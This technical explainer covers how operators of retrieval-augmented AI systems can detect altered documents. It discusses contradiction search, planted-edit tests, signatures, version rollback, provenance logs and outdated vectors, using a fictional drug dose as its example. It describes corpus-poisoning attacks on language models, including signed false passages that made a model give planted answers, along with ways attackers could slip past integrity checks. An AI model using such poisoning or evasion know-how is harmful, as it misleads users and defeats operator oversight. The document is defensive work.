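Real figures from Wikipedia are similar. Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* gives results for a model that predicts which edits people will revert, with the cut-off set for each language so that the model flags about 15% of the edits that people don't revert. The table compares two of the languages with the assumed corpus.

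| Collection | Edits | Harmful or reverted | Caught | False alarms | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed corpus | 10,000 | 20 | 17 | 1,497 | 89 |
| Urdu Wikipedia | 808,440 | 1,526 | 1,219 | 125,039 | 103 |
| German Wikipedia | 3,381,092 | 135,169 | 108,265 | 486,875 | 4.5 |

The model caught about 80% of reverted edits on both German and Urdu Wikipedia. Its alarms were much more useful on German Wikipedia because people reverted 4% of edits there, compared with 0.19% on Urdu Wikipedia. An operator who wants to estimate the workload from a detector's accuracy therefore also needs to know roughly how common harmful edits are.

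A program that undoes edits automatically needs a stricter cut-off. Staff on Wikimedia Phabricator estimated a false-positive rate of about 1% for Automoderator, Wikimedia's tool for doing this. Another option is to leave the decision to people, as with a bot for a small wiki described in a talk at Wikimania (2026). A language model reads the changes and reports suspicious ones to moderators, who can undo an edit with one click.

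#### Reading the riskiest edits first

Reading the 1,514 alarms is still less work than reviewing without a detector. A reviewer who read the edits in random order would have to read about 8,400 of them, more than five times as many, to find 84% of the harmful ones. At ten seconds per edit, reading the alarms would take a little over four hours.

Ranking edits by risk score, rather than only flagging some of them, lets the reviewer choose where to stop. With the Wikidata model of Trokhymovych and colleagues, the riskiest 4% of edits contained 70% of the vandalism, the riskiest 9% contained 90%, and the riskiest 29% contained 99%. With Wikimedia's older tool, reaching 99% took 55% of the edits. If the assumed corpus followed the newer model's pattern, the 400 riskiest edits would include 14 of the 20 harmful ones, and the 900 riskiest would include 18. Reaching 99% would mean checking another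 2,000 edits to find at most two more harmful ones.

The ranking should also account for the possible damage. For example, a 5% chance that a dose is wrong deserves attention before a 50% chance that a room number is wrong.

This example assumes that the other 9,980 edits leave the meaning unchanged, but many real edits are legitimate updates that change it. If 1,000 of them corrected or updated a fact, a perfect detector of meaning changes would flag them along with the 20 harmful edits. Somebody would still have to check whether each new claim was right, or at least whether the person responsible had approved it.

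### Testing with planted edits

An operator can estimate how many harmful edits a monitor misses by planting some in a copy of the corpus and counting how many it catches. If it catches all of them, the miss rate could still be above zero. With a true miss rate of m, and if each edit is an independent trial, the chance of catching 60 out of 60 is (1 − m)⁶⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

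so a perfect score on 60 edits puts the miss rate below about 5% with 95% confidence. One miss would raise the limit to about 8%. A limit of 1% would require about 300 edits without a miss.

The limit applies only to the kind of edit the operator planted. If all 60 edits changed a dose, it doesn't cover deleted conditions, and testing all six kinds in the dosing passage to the same standard would take 360 edits. Who writes the edits matters too. Frias found that a repair that worked on one set failed on a separately written one. It would be better to use several authors and to include real mistakes, such as errors the operator's own parser has made.

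Each planted edit also has to change the meaning of the document. Fasolino's experiment showed that a program may fail to make the edit at all, and a deleted fact may still appear elsewhere in the document. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a medical note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. The others usually failed because the fact was still in the note or the note no longer read naturally. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. If the dosing manual repeats the blood pressure condition on the next page, deleting it once may leave the document's meaning unchanged, and a monitor may be right to raise no alarm.

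The test also needs realistic harmless edits, since a monitor that flagged everything would catch 60 out of 60 too. An operator can also mix a few planted edits into the reviewers' queue to check whether they still notice a changed dose after hundreds of false alarms, as long as the planted text never reaches the live corpus.

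## What can be found when there is no trusted copy?

Without an earlier version to compare, a monitor can check a statement only if another document or an outside source covers the same fact, or if the fact has to fit with others in the same text. For example, if a dosing rule gives the daily dose of quorbine as 50 mg and a leaflet elsewhere in the corpus gives it as 5 mg, the two conflict. If the dose appears only in the rule, nothing in the corpus can show that it is wrong.

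### Searching a collection for contradictions

A search for contradictions can't compare every statement with every other one, because even 1,755 statements make about 1.5 million pairs. Programs therefore split the documents into single facts, such as "the daily dose of quorbine is 5 mg", and retrieve only the passages most similar to each fact. A language model then judges whether any of those passages contradicts the fact, and a person checks the doubtful cases. Embeddings work well for the retrieval step because they hardly distinguish 5 mg from 50 mg, so a search for a statement with one dose will usually find a similar statement with the other.

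*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this kind called CLAIRE. An ordinary fact-checking program can stop once it finds a passage that supports a claim, but CLAIRE keeps looking for one that refutes it. In one case, a Wikipedia article gave 1515 as the year a French nobleman received a title, while a table in another article gave 1492, the year he was born.

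CLAIRE checked 700 facts drawn at random from English Wikipedia and flagged 44. People confirmed 23 of those, so at least 3.3% of the facts contradicted something else in Wikipedia (99% interval: 1.6% to 5.0%). The true rate is probably higher, because CLAIRE may have missed some.

On a test set of 478 facts, 41% of them inconsistent, CLAIRE had an AUROC of 75.1%. A simpler system that retrieved 20 passages and called the language model once scored 73.0%, so the longer search helped only a little. Both used GPT-4o, and newer models would probably do better. False alarms often came from different people with the same name, from rounding, or from figures for different years. In a dosing manual, separate doses for adults and children could cause similar false alarms.

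Numerical discrepancies made up 54.7% of the inconsistencies the researchers collected, and in 42% of these the numbers, often years, differed by one. This is encouraging for document collections that contain doses, because changed numbers are among the edits that embeddings detect worst.

CLAIRE also helped people find inconsistencies. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors spent 30 minutes searching one article with CLAIRE and 30 minutes searching another with any other tools they liked. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies with CLAIRE. All the articles contained several known inconsistencies, so the benefit might be smaller in a collection with fewer of them.

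### Finding rules that conflict

A newer system, *CLASH* (As Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026), searches workplace policies for conflicting rules. A clause such as "The supervisor shall approve all requests" is hard to match on its own because it doesn't specify which requests. CLASH has a language model write a sentence of context for each clause before embedding it. On a university's regulations, adding this context raised the share of planted contradictions that appeared in the top 20 search results from 74% to 98%. The model also writes an imaginary clause that would contradict the real one, and CLASH ranks passages partly by their similarity to the imaginary clause.

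In 100 policy documents from a local government, these steps reduced 1.5 million possible pairs of clauses to about 31,000. GPT-5 mini cut those to 490, and GPT-5.1 then reread each pair with the five clauses on either side of each clause. It found 76 of 100 planted contradictions and raised five false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.840. Without the surrounding clauses, it found 81 but raised 29 false alarms, often because the missing text contained an exception that made two rules compatible. The best F1 scores on two other collections were 0.869 and 0.921.

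These scores probably overstate how well CLASH would work on an ordinary corpus. The researchers wrote the contradictions for two of the three collections themselves, and they didn't count false alarms that involved a planted clause. A monitor without a trusted copy also depends heavily on comparisons between documents, where contradictions were harder to find. In the local government policies, the models found only 55 to 59% of the contradictions between two documents, compared with 82 to 94% of those within a document.

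Some harmful edits don't create a contradiction. CLASH defines two rules as contradictory if both apply to some situation and no course of action satisfies both. The table applies this definition to the dosing passage, assuming that a leaflet elsewhere in the corpus still has the original wording.

| Edit | What the altered rule requires | Can a nurse follow both versions? |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 50 mg of quorbine | No |
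| Negation | Quorbine for patients with kidney failure | No |
| Order or role | Zelphate two hours before quorbine | No |
| Strength of obligation | Adults "should" take the dose | Yes, by giving the dose |
| Entity | No quorbine for patients with liver failure | Yes, by withholding it from both groups |
| Deleted condition | The dose for adults with any blood pressure | Yes, by giving it to all of them |

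So even a perfect contradiction detector with a perfect second source would miss three of the six edits. A word-by-word comparison could find them if the leaflet used nearly the same sentences. An operator can look for near-duplicate passages in different documents and compare each pair as if one were an older version of the other. The operator would still need to review the differences, because two documents may differ for good reasons.

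### Checking new text before it enters the corpus

*Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a system that checks for conflicts whenever someone uploads a document. The system finds the 30 stored chunks most similar to each new chunk and discards any that come from the same file or have a cosine similarity of 0.55 or less. GPT-4o mini then compares the new chunk with each remaining one. If it finds a conflict, the system holds the new chunk back until a person chooses to keep one version or both.

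Zahweh and colleagues tested a model on 200 PDFs, half of them altered versions of the others. Of the conflicts the model reported, 95.1% were real, and it found 78.7% of the real ones. The conflicts it missed were typically between chunks that were identical except for one name or number. The model identified the difference but classed it as immaterial, much as some language-model judges approved small edits in Kaliutau's experiment. An altered dose in an otherwise unchanged passage is the same kind of difference. Prompting the model to treat every changed number as important might help, but Zahweh and colleagues didn't test this.

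Real contradictions were harder to detect. The model detected 67.4% of 190 pairs of conflicting Wikipedia passages. Some pairs were worded too differently to pass the similarity filter, so the whole system would have detected 59.5%.

The check still reduced how often the system retrieved altered text, from 85% to 18% of the 200 questions about an altered passage. The researchers simulated a reviewer who always chose the correct version, but a real reviewer who sees 5 mg in one document and 50 mg in another may not know which is right. The check also can't catch edits that someone makes directly in the database, because they skip the upload step.

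### Conflicts that pairwise checks miss

Another approach collects facts in an index instead of comparing passages. *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (González and Díaz, 2026) uses a language model to extract each fact as an entity, a relation and a value, such as quorbine, daily dose and 5 mg. A program then groups the facts by entity and relation, and reports a conflict if two documents give different values. The index records which documents each value came from, so a reviewer can go straight to them.

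Their program's weak point is matching. It ignores capital letters and accents but doesn't recognise synonyms, so it would treat "kidney failure" and "renal failure" as different entities and miss a conflict between statements about them. It would also report a conflict between 5 mg and 0.005 g, which are equal. It could report another false conflict if the language model extracted an adult's dose and a child's dose without recording whom each was for.

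Claims can also conflict as a group even when no two of them conflict. Suppose one document requires quorbine exactly two hours before zelphate, a second schedules quorbine for 7:00 and a third schedules zelphate for 8:00. Any two of these can be true together, but all three can't. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, prove that the same problem can occur in much larger sets. Their method has a language model check a whole set of claims for conflict. If it finds one, the program repeatedly divides the set until it isolates a smallest group of claims that can't all be true. This works only if retrieval has put the relevant claims in the same set, which is less likely when they are about different subjects.

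### Contradictions that were already there

A large collection probably contains many innocent contradictions, so finding one is weak evidence of tampering. If a corpus of 100,000 chunks had ten facts per chunk and contradicted itself as often as Wikipedia does, about 33,000 of its million facts would conflict with another fact in it. The conflicts that 50 harmful edits added would be hard to notice among these.

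Some collections are probably more consistent. When As Sami and colleagues looked for contradictions that nobody had planted, they found none in the local government policies, three in the university's regulations and two in a 750-page manual on US federal civilian employment. One university policy required staff to report discrimination on the "Equal Opportunity Report Form", while another named a different form. People reviewed only the pairs that several language models had judged contradictory, so the search may have missed others. Still, when a collection has so few known conflicts, every new one is worth investigating.

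An operator could also save the list of conflicts from each search and review only the new ones. This doesn't require old copies of the documents, but the first search has to come before the harmful edit.

A contradiction doesn't show which side is wrong, and counting the documents on each side can mislead, because ten leaflets that give a dose of 50 mg may all derive from the same faulty page. An editor who changes every mention of a dose, or the one source it is copied from, leaves no contradiction to find. A wrong dose that appears only once doesn't create a contradiction either.

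### Checking a document against itself

Some documents repeat information in a way that a simple program can check. For example, a patient's chart might list 5 mg of quorbine for each of seven days and a weekly total of 35 mg. If one of the fives becomes 50, the daily doses add up to 80 mg. The excess of 45 mg suggests that a 5 was changed to 50. If the chart covers several drugs and also has totals for each day, the altered entry is where the row and column with wrong totals meet. The check fails if somebody changes the totals to match.

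Amounts written in both words and figures offer similar protection. When GLM-OCR misread a shipping total as USD 420,370.00, it copied the amount in words correctly, so a program that compared the two would have caught the error.

Other checks use general rules. A policy shouldn't expire before it takes effect, a blood test reported in litres probably has the wrong unit, and a reference to section 9 should lead to a section that exists. Checking that values fall within a plausible range can catch a body temperature of 98 °C. These checks need no second document and take almost no computation. They can also find a parser's mistakes, which may have been in the corpus from the beginning.

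However, these checks would find very little in the dosing passage. It has no totals, dates or cross-references, and "50 mg" is a valid quantity in a sensible unit. A range check would flag it only if someone had recorded a maximum dose for quorbine below 50 mg. A general limit for all drugs would have to be much higher, because some tablets contain hundreds of milligrams. The other five edits each leave a well-formed rule that passes all of these checks.

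Chunk overlap is more useful here. If someone changes the dosing rule in only one of the two stored chunks that contain it, an exact comparison of their shared text would reveal any of the six edits without a language model. The comparison would miss an edit to the source file or a parser error, since either would affect both chunks. The system built by Zahweh and colleagues doesn't make this comparison because it skips pairs from the same file.

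Careful authors also leave inconsistencies that simple rules would be unlikely to catch. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) collected 384 of them from 353 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference, and grouped them into 15 categories by which elements of the paper disagree. This sample doesn't establish how common such inconsistencies are in papers generally, but it shows that people can write and submit a document without noticing that its parts conflict.

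A language model can check a document for errors without fixed rules, but it may be especially poor at finding wrong doses. *MedRECT* (2025) tested 11 models on clinical texts with artificial errors in single sentences. For dosage errors, accuracy at locating the wrong sentence fell as low as 0.0% and 12.5%. A wrong dose usually leaves the sentence grammatical and medically sensible, so a reader has to know the right dose to notice it.

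### Comparing documents with outside knowledge

A model's memory can serve as the outside source. *ConflictRAG* (2026) has a language model answer a question from memory and again with the retrieved documents, then checks whether the two answers conflict. This could expose a false statement about a famous event or a common drug. It can't help with quorbine, which the model has never encountered, or with a hospital's private rules. It would also raise false alarms when the documents are right and the model is wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 answered only 78.6% of the RAGStress exam questions correctly without articles, so its memory could conflict with up to about a fifth of the correct articles.

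Structured databases are easier to inspect and correct. A knowledge graph stores facts as connections between two things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. A program can convert a document's statements to the same form and look them up in the graph.

In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues used a biomedical knowledge graph to screen a language model's medical answers. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, they replaced 0.001% of a model's training data with medical misinformation, which increased harmful answers by 4.8% while leaving scores on standard tests unchanged. The screen had a recall of 91.9% and an F1 score of 85.7%, which imply that about 80% of its alarms were correct. Because the study screened a model's answers, it doesn't show how well the method would work on stored documents, where the false statement may be one altered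 detail in a long, otherwise correct text.

A knowledge graph can flag the altered dose only if it contains quorbine's dose. Even then, it probably wouldn't record whether a rule uses "must" or "should", or that the dose applies only to adults with normal blood pressure. If the graph lists kidney failure but not liver failure as a reason to avoid quorbine, the program needs a rule for interpreting the absence. A program that treated every missing fact as false would flag many correct statements.

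Comparisons between Wikipedia and Wikidata, its companion database, show how noisy this can be. In *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs*, Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy (2026) took 2,870 questions with answers from Wikipedia tables and had a language model translate each question into a Wikidata query. With the largest model they tried, about half of the questions produced an answer to compare, and 61.4% of those answers didn't fully match the table.

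Many of the mismatches weren't errors in either source. In 20.7% of the comparisons, one source simply gave more detail, and in another 2.0% the answers came from different times. The remaining mismatches, 38.7% of the comparisons, were different answers, but in some of these the language model had queried the wrong thing. Smaller models produced more mismatches from the same questions, which confirms that some came from the queries. Even a real difference may not be an error. A Wikipedia table gives Dakar's elevation as 22 metres and Wikidata gives 10, perhaps because they refer to different places in the city.

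### Asking the same questions again

An operator can also keep a fixed set of test questions and compare the answers after every update. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning such a set after major changes to the documents and looking for new factual errors instead of requiring identical wording. The old answers partially record what the corpus used to support, so this method can work even if nobody kept the documents. But if the dose was already wrong when the operator saved the first answers, the test will treat it as correct.

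Answers also vary when nothing has changed. *RAGOps* (2025) points out that both the search and the language model can introduce random variation. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, measured the second kind by asking 400 questions twice with one collection of web pages and twice with a larger collection that included the first. Another language model judged whether the answers agreed. Answers from different collections disagreed 21.1% of the time, but two answers from the same collection already disagreed 10.9% of the time. The change in the collection therefore accounted for about 10 percentage points:

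$$\text{excess disagreement} = 21.1\% - 10.9\% \approx 10.2\%$$

An operator who asked each question once before and once after an update would thus see about 44 changed answers out of 400 even if the update had done nothing. A stricter rule is to flag a question only if the two old answers agree, the two new answers agree, and the new ones differ from the old. In Ning and Li's test, 40 questions met this standard. For example, when asked for Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, the system twice named the *Devastator* with the smaller collection and twice named the *Executor* with the larger one. An operator who watched only average accuracy would have missed most of these changes, because it fell by just 1.5 points. Some answers improved while others got worse, and in many cases neither the old answer nor the new one matched the reference.

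The larger collection replaced most of the retrieved pages, whereas a single edit would leave the retrieved text unchanged for most questions. A small edit should therefore change very few answers, and the operator would see a change only by asking one of the affected questions. If 400 questions each retrieve five chunks, they cover at most 2,000 chunks, or 2% of a corpus of 100,000. They would reach about one of 50 edits made at random.

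A question that retrieves the edited chunk can still miss the edit. "What is the daily dose of quorbine?" should reveal the change from 5 to 50 mg, but not the missing condition about blood pressure. Finding that requires a question such as "Does the quorbine rule apply to adults with high blood pressure?" The dosing passage alone would need about six questions, one for each kind of edit, so it makes sense to write questions first for the rules where a mistake would do the most harm.

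A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the documents are sound. González and Díaz found several cases in which the answer matched the reference although the retrieved passages contradicted each other. If someone alters the dose in one document but an old leaflet still gives the correct 5 mg, the system may answer correctly during the test and then give the altered dose when a nurse words the question differently. Saving the retrieved passages with each answer would let a reviewer see the conflict before that happens.

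## What do signatures and provenance records prove?

Anyone who can replace both a chunk and its stored hash can hide an edit. Signatures and keyed hashes prevent this because making a valid one requires a secret key. They show that a text came from someone with the key and that it hasn't changed since, but not that it was correct to begin with.

### How signing works

A digital signature uses two keys. A hospital pharmacist who signs a dosing rule, for example, keeps a private key secret and gives out the matching public key. Her computer calculates the signature from the rule and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the text, but can't use that key to sign a different text.

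A keyed hash, or HMAC (hash-based message authentication code), uses one secret key k for both jobs. The program derives two values from it, k₁ and k₂, and hashes the text m twice:

$$\text{HMAC}_k(m) = H\big(k_1 \,\|\, H(k_2 \,\|\, m)\big)$$

To check a chunk's HMAC, a program recalculates it with the same secret key and compares the results. Anyone who can check an HMAC can therefore also forge one, so an HMAC can't show which of two key holders wrote a text. HMACs are most useful when a single program checks its own database.

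Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025), in *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose storing an HMAC with every entry in a shared collection, calculated from both the text and its embedding. If a check fails, the system treats the entry as tampered with and triggers a rollback. Their security argument assumes that special hardware protects the keys. Judging by their formula, the HMAC doesn't cover a version number, so someone could put back an old entry along with its old HMAC and the check would still pass.

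Signing the whole collection at once also protects against missing chunks. The publisher lists the hash of every file in a manifest and signs the manifest. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) applies this method to a "knowledge pack" of 950 passages and their vectors. A Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, checked the signature and hashes in about 4.4 milliseconds but took nearly 29 minutes to embed the same passages.

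The signer and the checker must use exactly the same form of the text. Bileve, a scheme for marking machine-written text, signs the numbers that stand for a model's tokens. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) found that 91.1% of unmodified texts failed Bileve's check, because splitting the finished text into tokens again gave different numbers. Every text passed when the checker used the stored numbers. An operator who signs parsed text should store that text, because a newer parser may space the words differently.

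### Old versions with valid signatures

Suppose the hospital lowered the dose of quorbine from 10 mg to 5 mg. The old file still has a valid signature, so someone could put it back without forging anything. This is called a rollback. To prevent it, the publisher includes a version number in each signed manifest, and the system rejects any update whose number isn't higher than its current one.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested nine invalid updates. Checking only the signature and hashes stopped three of them: one from an unknown signer, one with an altered passage and one with an index from a different build. The other six passed that check, and the table lists each one with the extra rule that stopped it.

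| Update | Rule that stopped it |
|---|---|
| An older version | The version number must be higher than the installed one |
| The current version, sent again | The version number must be higher than the installed one |
| A version past its expiry date | The expiry date must be in the future |
| A version built for another embedding model | The model must match the installed one |
| A version signed with a cancelled key | The key must not be on the list of cancelled keys |
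| The same, but naming the current key as its signer | The signature must fit the key that the manifest names |

The extra rules raised the median time only from 4.53 to 4.55 milliseconds. The last row comes from a bug in the researchers' own program, which accepted a signature from any key it knew, then checked whether the key *named in the manifest* had been cancelled. A thief with a cancelled key could pass both checks by naming the current key. The researchers found the bug in a review, fixed it and repeated the tests.

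These rules depend on information the system stores locally. Someone who can reset the stored version number can still install an old version, and the expiry rule needs a correct clock. Without a clock, a system can reject old updates but can't detect when someone is withholding a newer one.

### Logs, roles and second approvals

A public append-only log makes it harder to change a document for only some readers. The publisher enters every new version in the log, and systems reject versions that aren't in it. Someone who steals the publisher's key must then either log the altered version, which the publisher can find only by checking the log, or leave it out and have it rejected.

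Such records take little time or storage. Saidi (2026), in *MutMem V2*, reports that each signed change to an AI agent's stored memory took about 5 milliseconds and 966 bytes on one machine. At that size, 10,000 edits would take up less than 10 MB. Saidi also notes that someone who replaces both the records and every key used to check them can present a false but perfectly consistent history. The checker therefore has to receive at least one item, such as the fingerprint of the main public key, by a separate route.

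Rules about who may sign can limit the damage from one stolen key. In the system that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested in November 2026, one key is enough to add a chunk, but replacing or deleting an existing chunk requires signatures from several editors. Suppose two of three editors must sign, and each editor's key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two keys is

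$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

or about one in 3,400, compared with one in 100 for a single key. The benefit disappears if all three keys are on the same server.

The November test used 19 updates. Twelve were structural attacks, the kind that signatures, hashes, version numbers, approval rules or the log are supposed to stop. The system rejected all 12. Because the same researchers designed the rules and the attacks, this result shows that the rules work as intended but doesn't rule out that a real attacker could find another way in.

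The other seven cases were three legitimate updates, three attacks on the content, and one pack whose vectors were far from their text. The system handled five as expected. Both mistakes came from the contradiction screen described earlier. It quarantined a harmless addition, and it mishandled a poisoned addition on a topic the corpus didn't cover, presumably because the corpus contained nothing for the addition to contradict.

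The approval rule has a weakness in that it protects only existing text. Someone with the key for additions couldn't change "5 mg" in the dosing rule, but could add a new chunk giving the dose as 50 mg. An operator could require a second signature for additions too, at least for drug doses, but those additions would then take longer to approve.

### Signing an embedding together with its text

*VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) proposes VectorPin, a scheme that attaches a signed record to each embedding. The record contains a hash of the source text, a hash of the vector, the name of the embedding model and the time. Before hashing the text, VectorPin normalises it with NFC only.

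VectorPin reports different problems separately instead of giving a single pass-or-fail result, which helps an operator see what went wrong. The table shows how this works for the chunk with the dosing rule.

| Change to the stored chunk | Result of a full check |
|---|---|
| "5 mg" becomes "50 mg" in the text | Source mismatch |
| Somebody alters the vector | Vector tampered |
| The record names a different embedding model | Model mismatch |
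| An outsider signs a new record with another key | Unknown key or invalid signature |
| An old text, vector and record replace the current ones | Pass |

The last result follows from the design, since the old text and vector match the old record. Wanger describes a similar gap, in which somebody copies a chunk and its record into another collection. Operators can prevent this by adding the collection's name and the chunk's identifier to the signed record, but they would still need a version number to catch a rollback.

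VectorPin compares the text only if the operator's program supplies it. A program that checks only the signature each time it retrieves a chunk will miss the altered dose until a full check, which Wanger suggests running every hour or every night. A valid record also doesn't show that the model produced that vector from that text. A dishonest signer could pair the correct dosing rule with any vector, and the only way to find out is to embed the text again.

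### Product support and official guidance

Operators mostly have to build these protections themselves. Wanger reviewed the documentation of seven widely used vector stores (Qdrant, Pinecone, Weaviate, Milvus, Chroma, pgvector and FAISS) as of May 2026. None had a built-in check that stored vectors were unaltered, and none recorded signed provenance. Most could restrict access, and several could log it.

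In *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, recommends regularly auditing the knowledge base, accepting data only from verified sources, and keeping retrieval logs that nobody can alter. The document doesn't mention signatures or explain how to carry out the audits.

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency, two other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is more specific. It recommends that organisations sign the original data, that whoever revises it sign each revision, and that a signed, append-only ledger record the changes. It also recommends signing a dataset on arrival and storing each lasting update as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. An operator who did all this would have the version history that vector databases often lack.

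The guidance covers data used to train and operate AI systems, but its advice on signing revisions refers mainly to training data. It also recommends signatures that would withstand a quantum computer. VectorPin uses Ed25519, which a quantum computer could break, so an operator who wanted to follow the advice closely would have to replace the signature scheme.

### Errors that pass every check

*Beyond the Document* (2026) points out that a signature authenticates a statement, not the facts behind it. According to the NSA guidance, content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, can't by themselves show whether the content is true. A wrong dose can get a valid signature in several ways.

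The simplest error that a signature can't catch is a typing mistake. A pharmacist who is allowed to edit a rule types 50 instead of 5 and signs it. The key is valid, the version number is new and the log entry is in order. A second approver might notice the mistake, but only by reading the number. An approver who sees the whole page and a request to confirm "minor corrections" may well miss it, so the approval screen should show the text that changed.

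A stolen key, or a dishonest employee with a real one, has the same effect. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis took 30 questions that a small language model had answered correctly and added five short false passages for each, in a new pack signed with the proper key. Both versions of their checker accepted the pack. The model then answered none of the 30 questions correctly. It gave the planted answer to 14, declined to answer 15 and gave some other answer to one. Further checks compared the answers with the retrieved passages, but they stopped only one of the 14 planted answers because the passages were false too.

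That test added 150 passages to 950, a much larger change than one altered dose, but the signature check would also accept a one-digit edit. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) reports a similar result for the altered numbers in Patil's RAGShield study. When the system checked only the documents' provenance, an insider with valid signing credentials succeeded as often as with no defence.

The text can also change before anyone signs it. An operator who first downloaded and signed the US veterans' dataset in April 2025, a month after "gender" became "sex", would have a valid signature on the altered version. If the publisher had signed every version, the signatures would have revealed the unlogged second version from March, though not which word was right.

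Finally, a program can damage a signed document while processing it. When GLM-OCR misread the shipping total, a signature on the original page would have stayed valid. If the operator had then signed the parsed text, that signature would have been valid too. The operator can also sign a record of each step that links the hash of the page to the hash of the parsed text and names the parser and its version. Wanger recommends in-toto, an existing system for recording the steps of software production, for this. Such a record doesn't reveal the misread digit, but once somebody finds it, the operator can use the records to list every other document that went through the same parser.

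Anything that a system derives from a document also needs a record. LightRAG, for example, uses a language model to extract descriptions of things and their relationships from each document, then puts these into the prompt along with the chunks. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a filter that blocked chunks from any document whose hash was not on an approved list. No blocked chunk reached the prompt, but some attacks still succeeded, all through the descriptions. When the researchers left a genuine amendment off the list, its wording still got past the filter in 14 of the 16 cases they could measure. The filter also could not distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine amendment, which people who consult regulations especially need.

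### Tracing an error after someone finds it

Provenance records are most useful once somebody has noticed that a dose is wrong. If the altered chunk has a valid signature, the record shows which key signed it and in which version the dose changed. Suppose 25 editors together make 10,000 edits a year, or about eight each per week. A reviewer who suspects carelessness or a stolen key can start with the eight or so edits signed with that key in the same week.

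An invalid signature means the text was changed outside the normal update process, probably in the database or in storage. An operator who checks every chunk nightly can date the change to within a day. For signed edits, the date in the log is more reliable than the date in the signed record, because someone who steals the signing key can sign a record with a false date but can't easily insert an entry into last month's log.

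An operator who keeps the retrieval logs that OWASP recommends can also use the date to find every question that retrieved the chunk after the dose changed, and then contact the people who may have received the wrong answer.

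## How can one check that stored vectors still match their text?

A retrieval system finds chunks by their vectors, but a person who inspects the corpus reads only the text. Someone may correct the text without updating its vector, or the vector alone may change. In both cases every document reads correctly, but the system can miss the right chunk or retrieve the wrong one.

### When the text changes and the vector doesn't

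Vector databases often let an operator change one part of a record and leave the rest. Pinecone's documentation page *Update a record* (2026) describes a call that can change a record's vector, metadata or both. If the metadata holds the chunk's text, correcting only the text leaves the old vector in place. The call can also change the metadata, but not the vectors, of every record that matches a filter, so one command could leave many vectors out of date. According to Pinecone's *update data*, a call with a nonexistent ID changes nothing but still returns the usual success code, so an operator who mistypes an ID may believe that a new vector has replaced the old one.

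The harm from an outdated vector depends on how much the text has changed. If someone corrects a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg in a 200-token chunk, the correct vector is only about 0.3 degrees from the old one, by the dilution estimate. The system will almost always still find the chunk, and the language model will read the corrected dose. But if an editor replaces the quorbine rule with a rule for another drug, the system will keep retrieving the chunk for questions about quorbine and may miss it for questions about the new drug.

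Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Code Changes Need Re-embedding?*, measured how outdated vectors affect code search. They followed 2,366 functions through 8,936 real updates in ten projects, then checked whether replacing a function's old vector changed which relevant functions appeared in the top ten results. It did for 23 to 56% of functions, depending on the project, among those whose vectors had moved more than the project median and that already appeared in the results of at least three queries. These changes were much larger than a corrected dose. For functions with changes to their bodies, the median vector movement was about 6 to 18 degrees.

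Comparing hashes of the stored and current text can reveal an outdated vector without computing a new embedding. Qdrant's *Incremental Embedding Updates*, a tutorial from another database maker, describes a program that stores the SHA-256 hash of each chunk's text next to its vector. On every run, the program hashes the current source text and embeds only the chunks whose hash has changed. It also records the embedding model and the version of the program that prepared the text, and it re-embeds the whole collection if either changes. Zhao and colleagues found that skipping functions whose text matched the indexed version was safe in all ten projects. In the project where developers most often undid their own edits, this avoided 49% of the embedding work.

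The tutorial's comparison would miss a direct edit to the text in the database unless the program also hashed the stored text. An operator can prevent many mismatches by updating the text and vector in a single transaction, which changes both or neither. In the *Beyond Similarity Search* benchmark, this removed the delay between the two updates.

### When the vector changes and the text doesn't

A storage fault, a faulty migration or a person with write access can change a vector without changing its text, so the hash of the text still matches. If the operator computed the vectors, a hash of each vector detects the change, and signed embeddings such as VectorPin protect that hash.

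A publisher may also supply a signed package of text and vectors, because embedding is slow on small devices. The signature will still be valid if the vectors were wrong before the publisher signed them, so the recipient has to embed the text again and compare the results with the supplied vectors.

The comparison usually needs some tolerance, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of addition. A computer that kept only three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 from left to right, but as 101 if it added the two small numbers first. Inside an embedding model, the order can change with the processor and even with the batch size.

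Compressed storage adds much larger differences. Eight-bit storage rounds each number to one of 256 levels. Product quantisation splits the vector into short groups of numbers and replaces each group with the index of the closest entry in a codebook, a list of typical groups. With groups of eight numbers and a codebook of 256 entries, a vector of 384 numbers shrinks from 1,536 bytes to 48, but the database can recover only an approximation of the original vector.

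The table gives the angles that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured between versions of the same vector that no one had tampered with. The storage figures are the largest angles they found in each of several collections, using two embedding models.

| Source of the difference | Angle |
|---|---|
| Same model on an x86 and an ARM processor | Up to 0.04° |
| 16-bit storage | Up to 0.03° |
| 8-bit storage | 0.35–0.56° |
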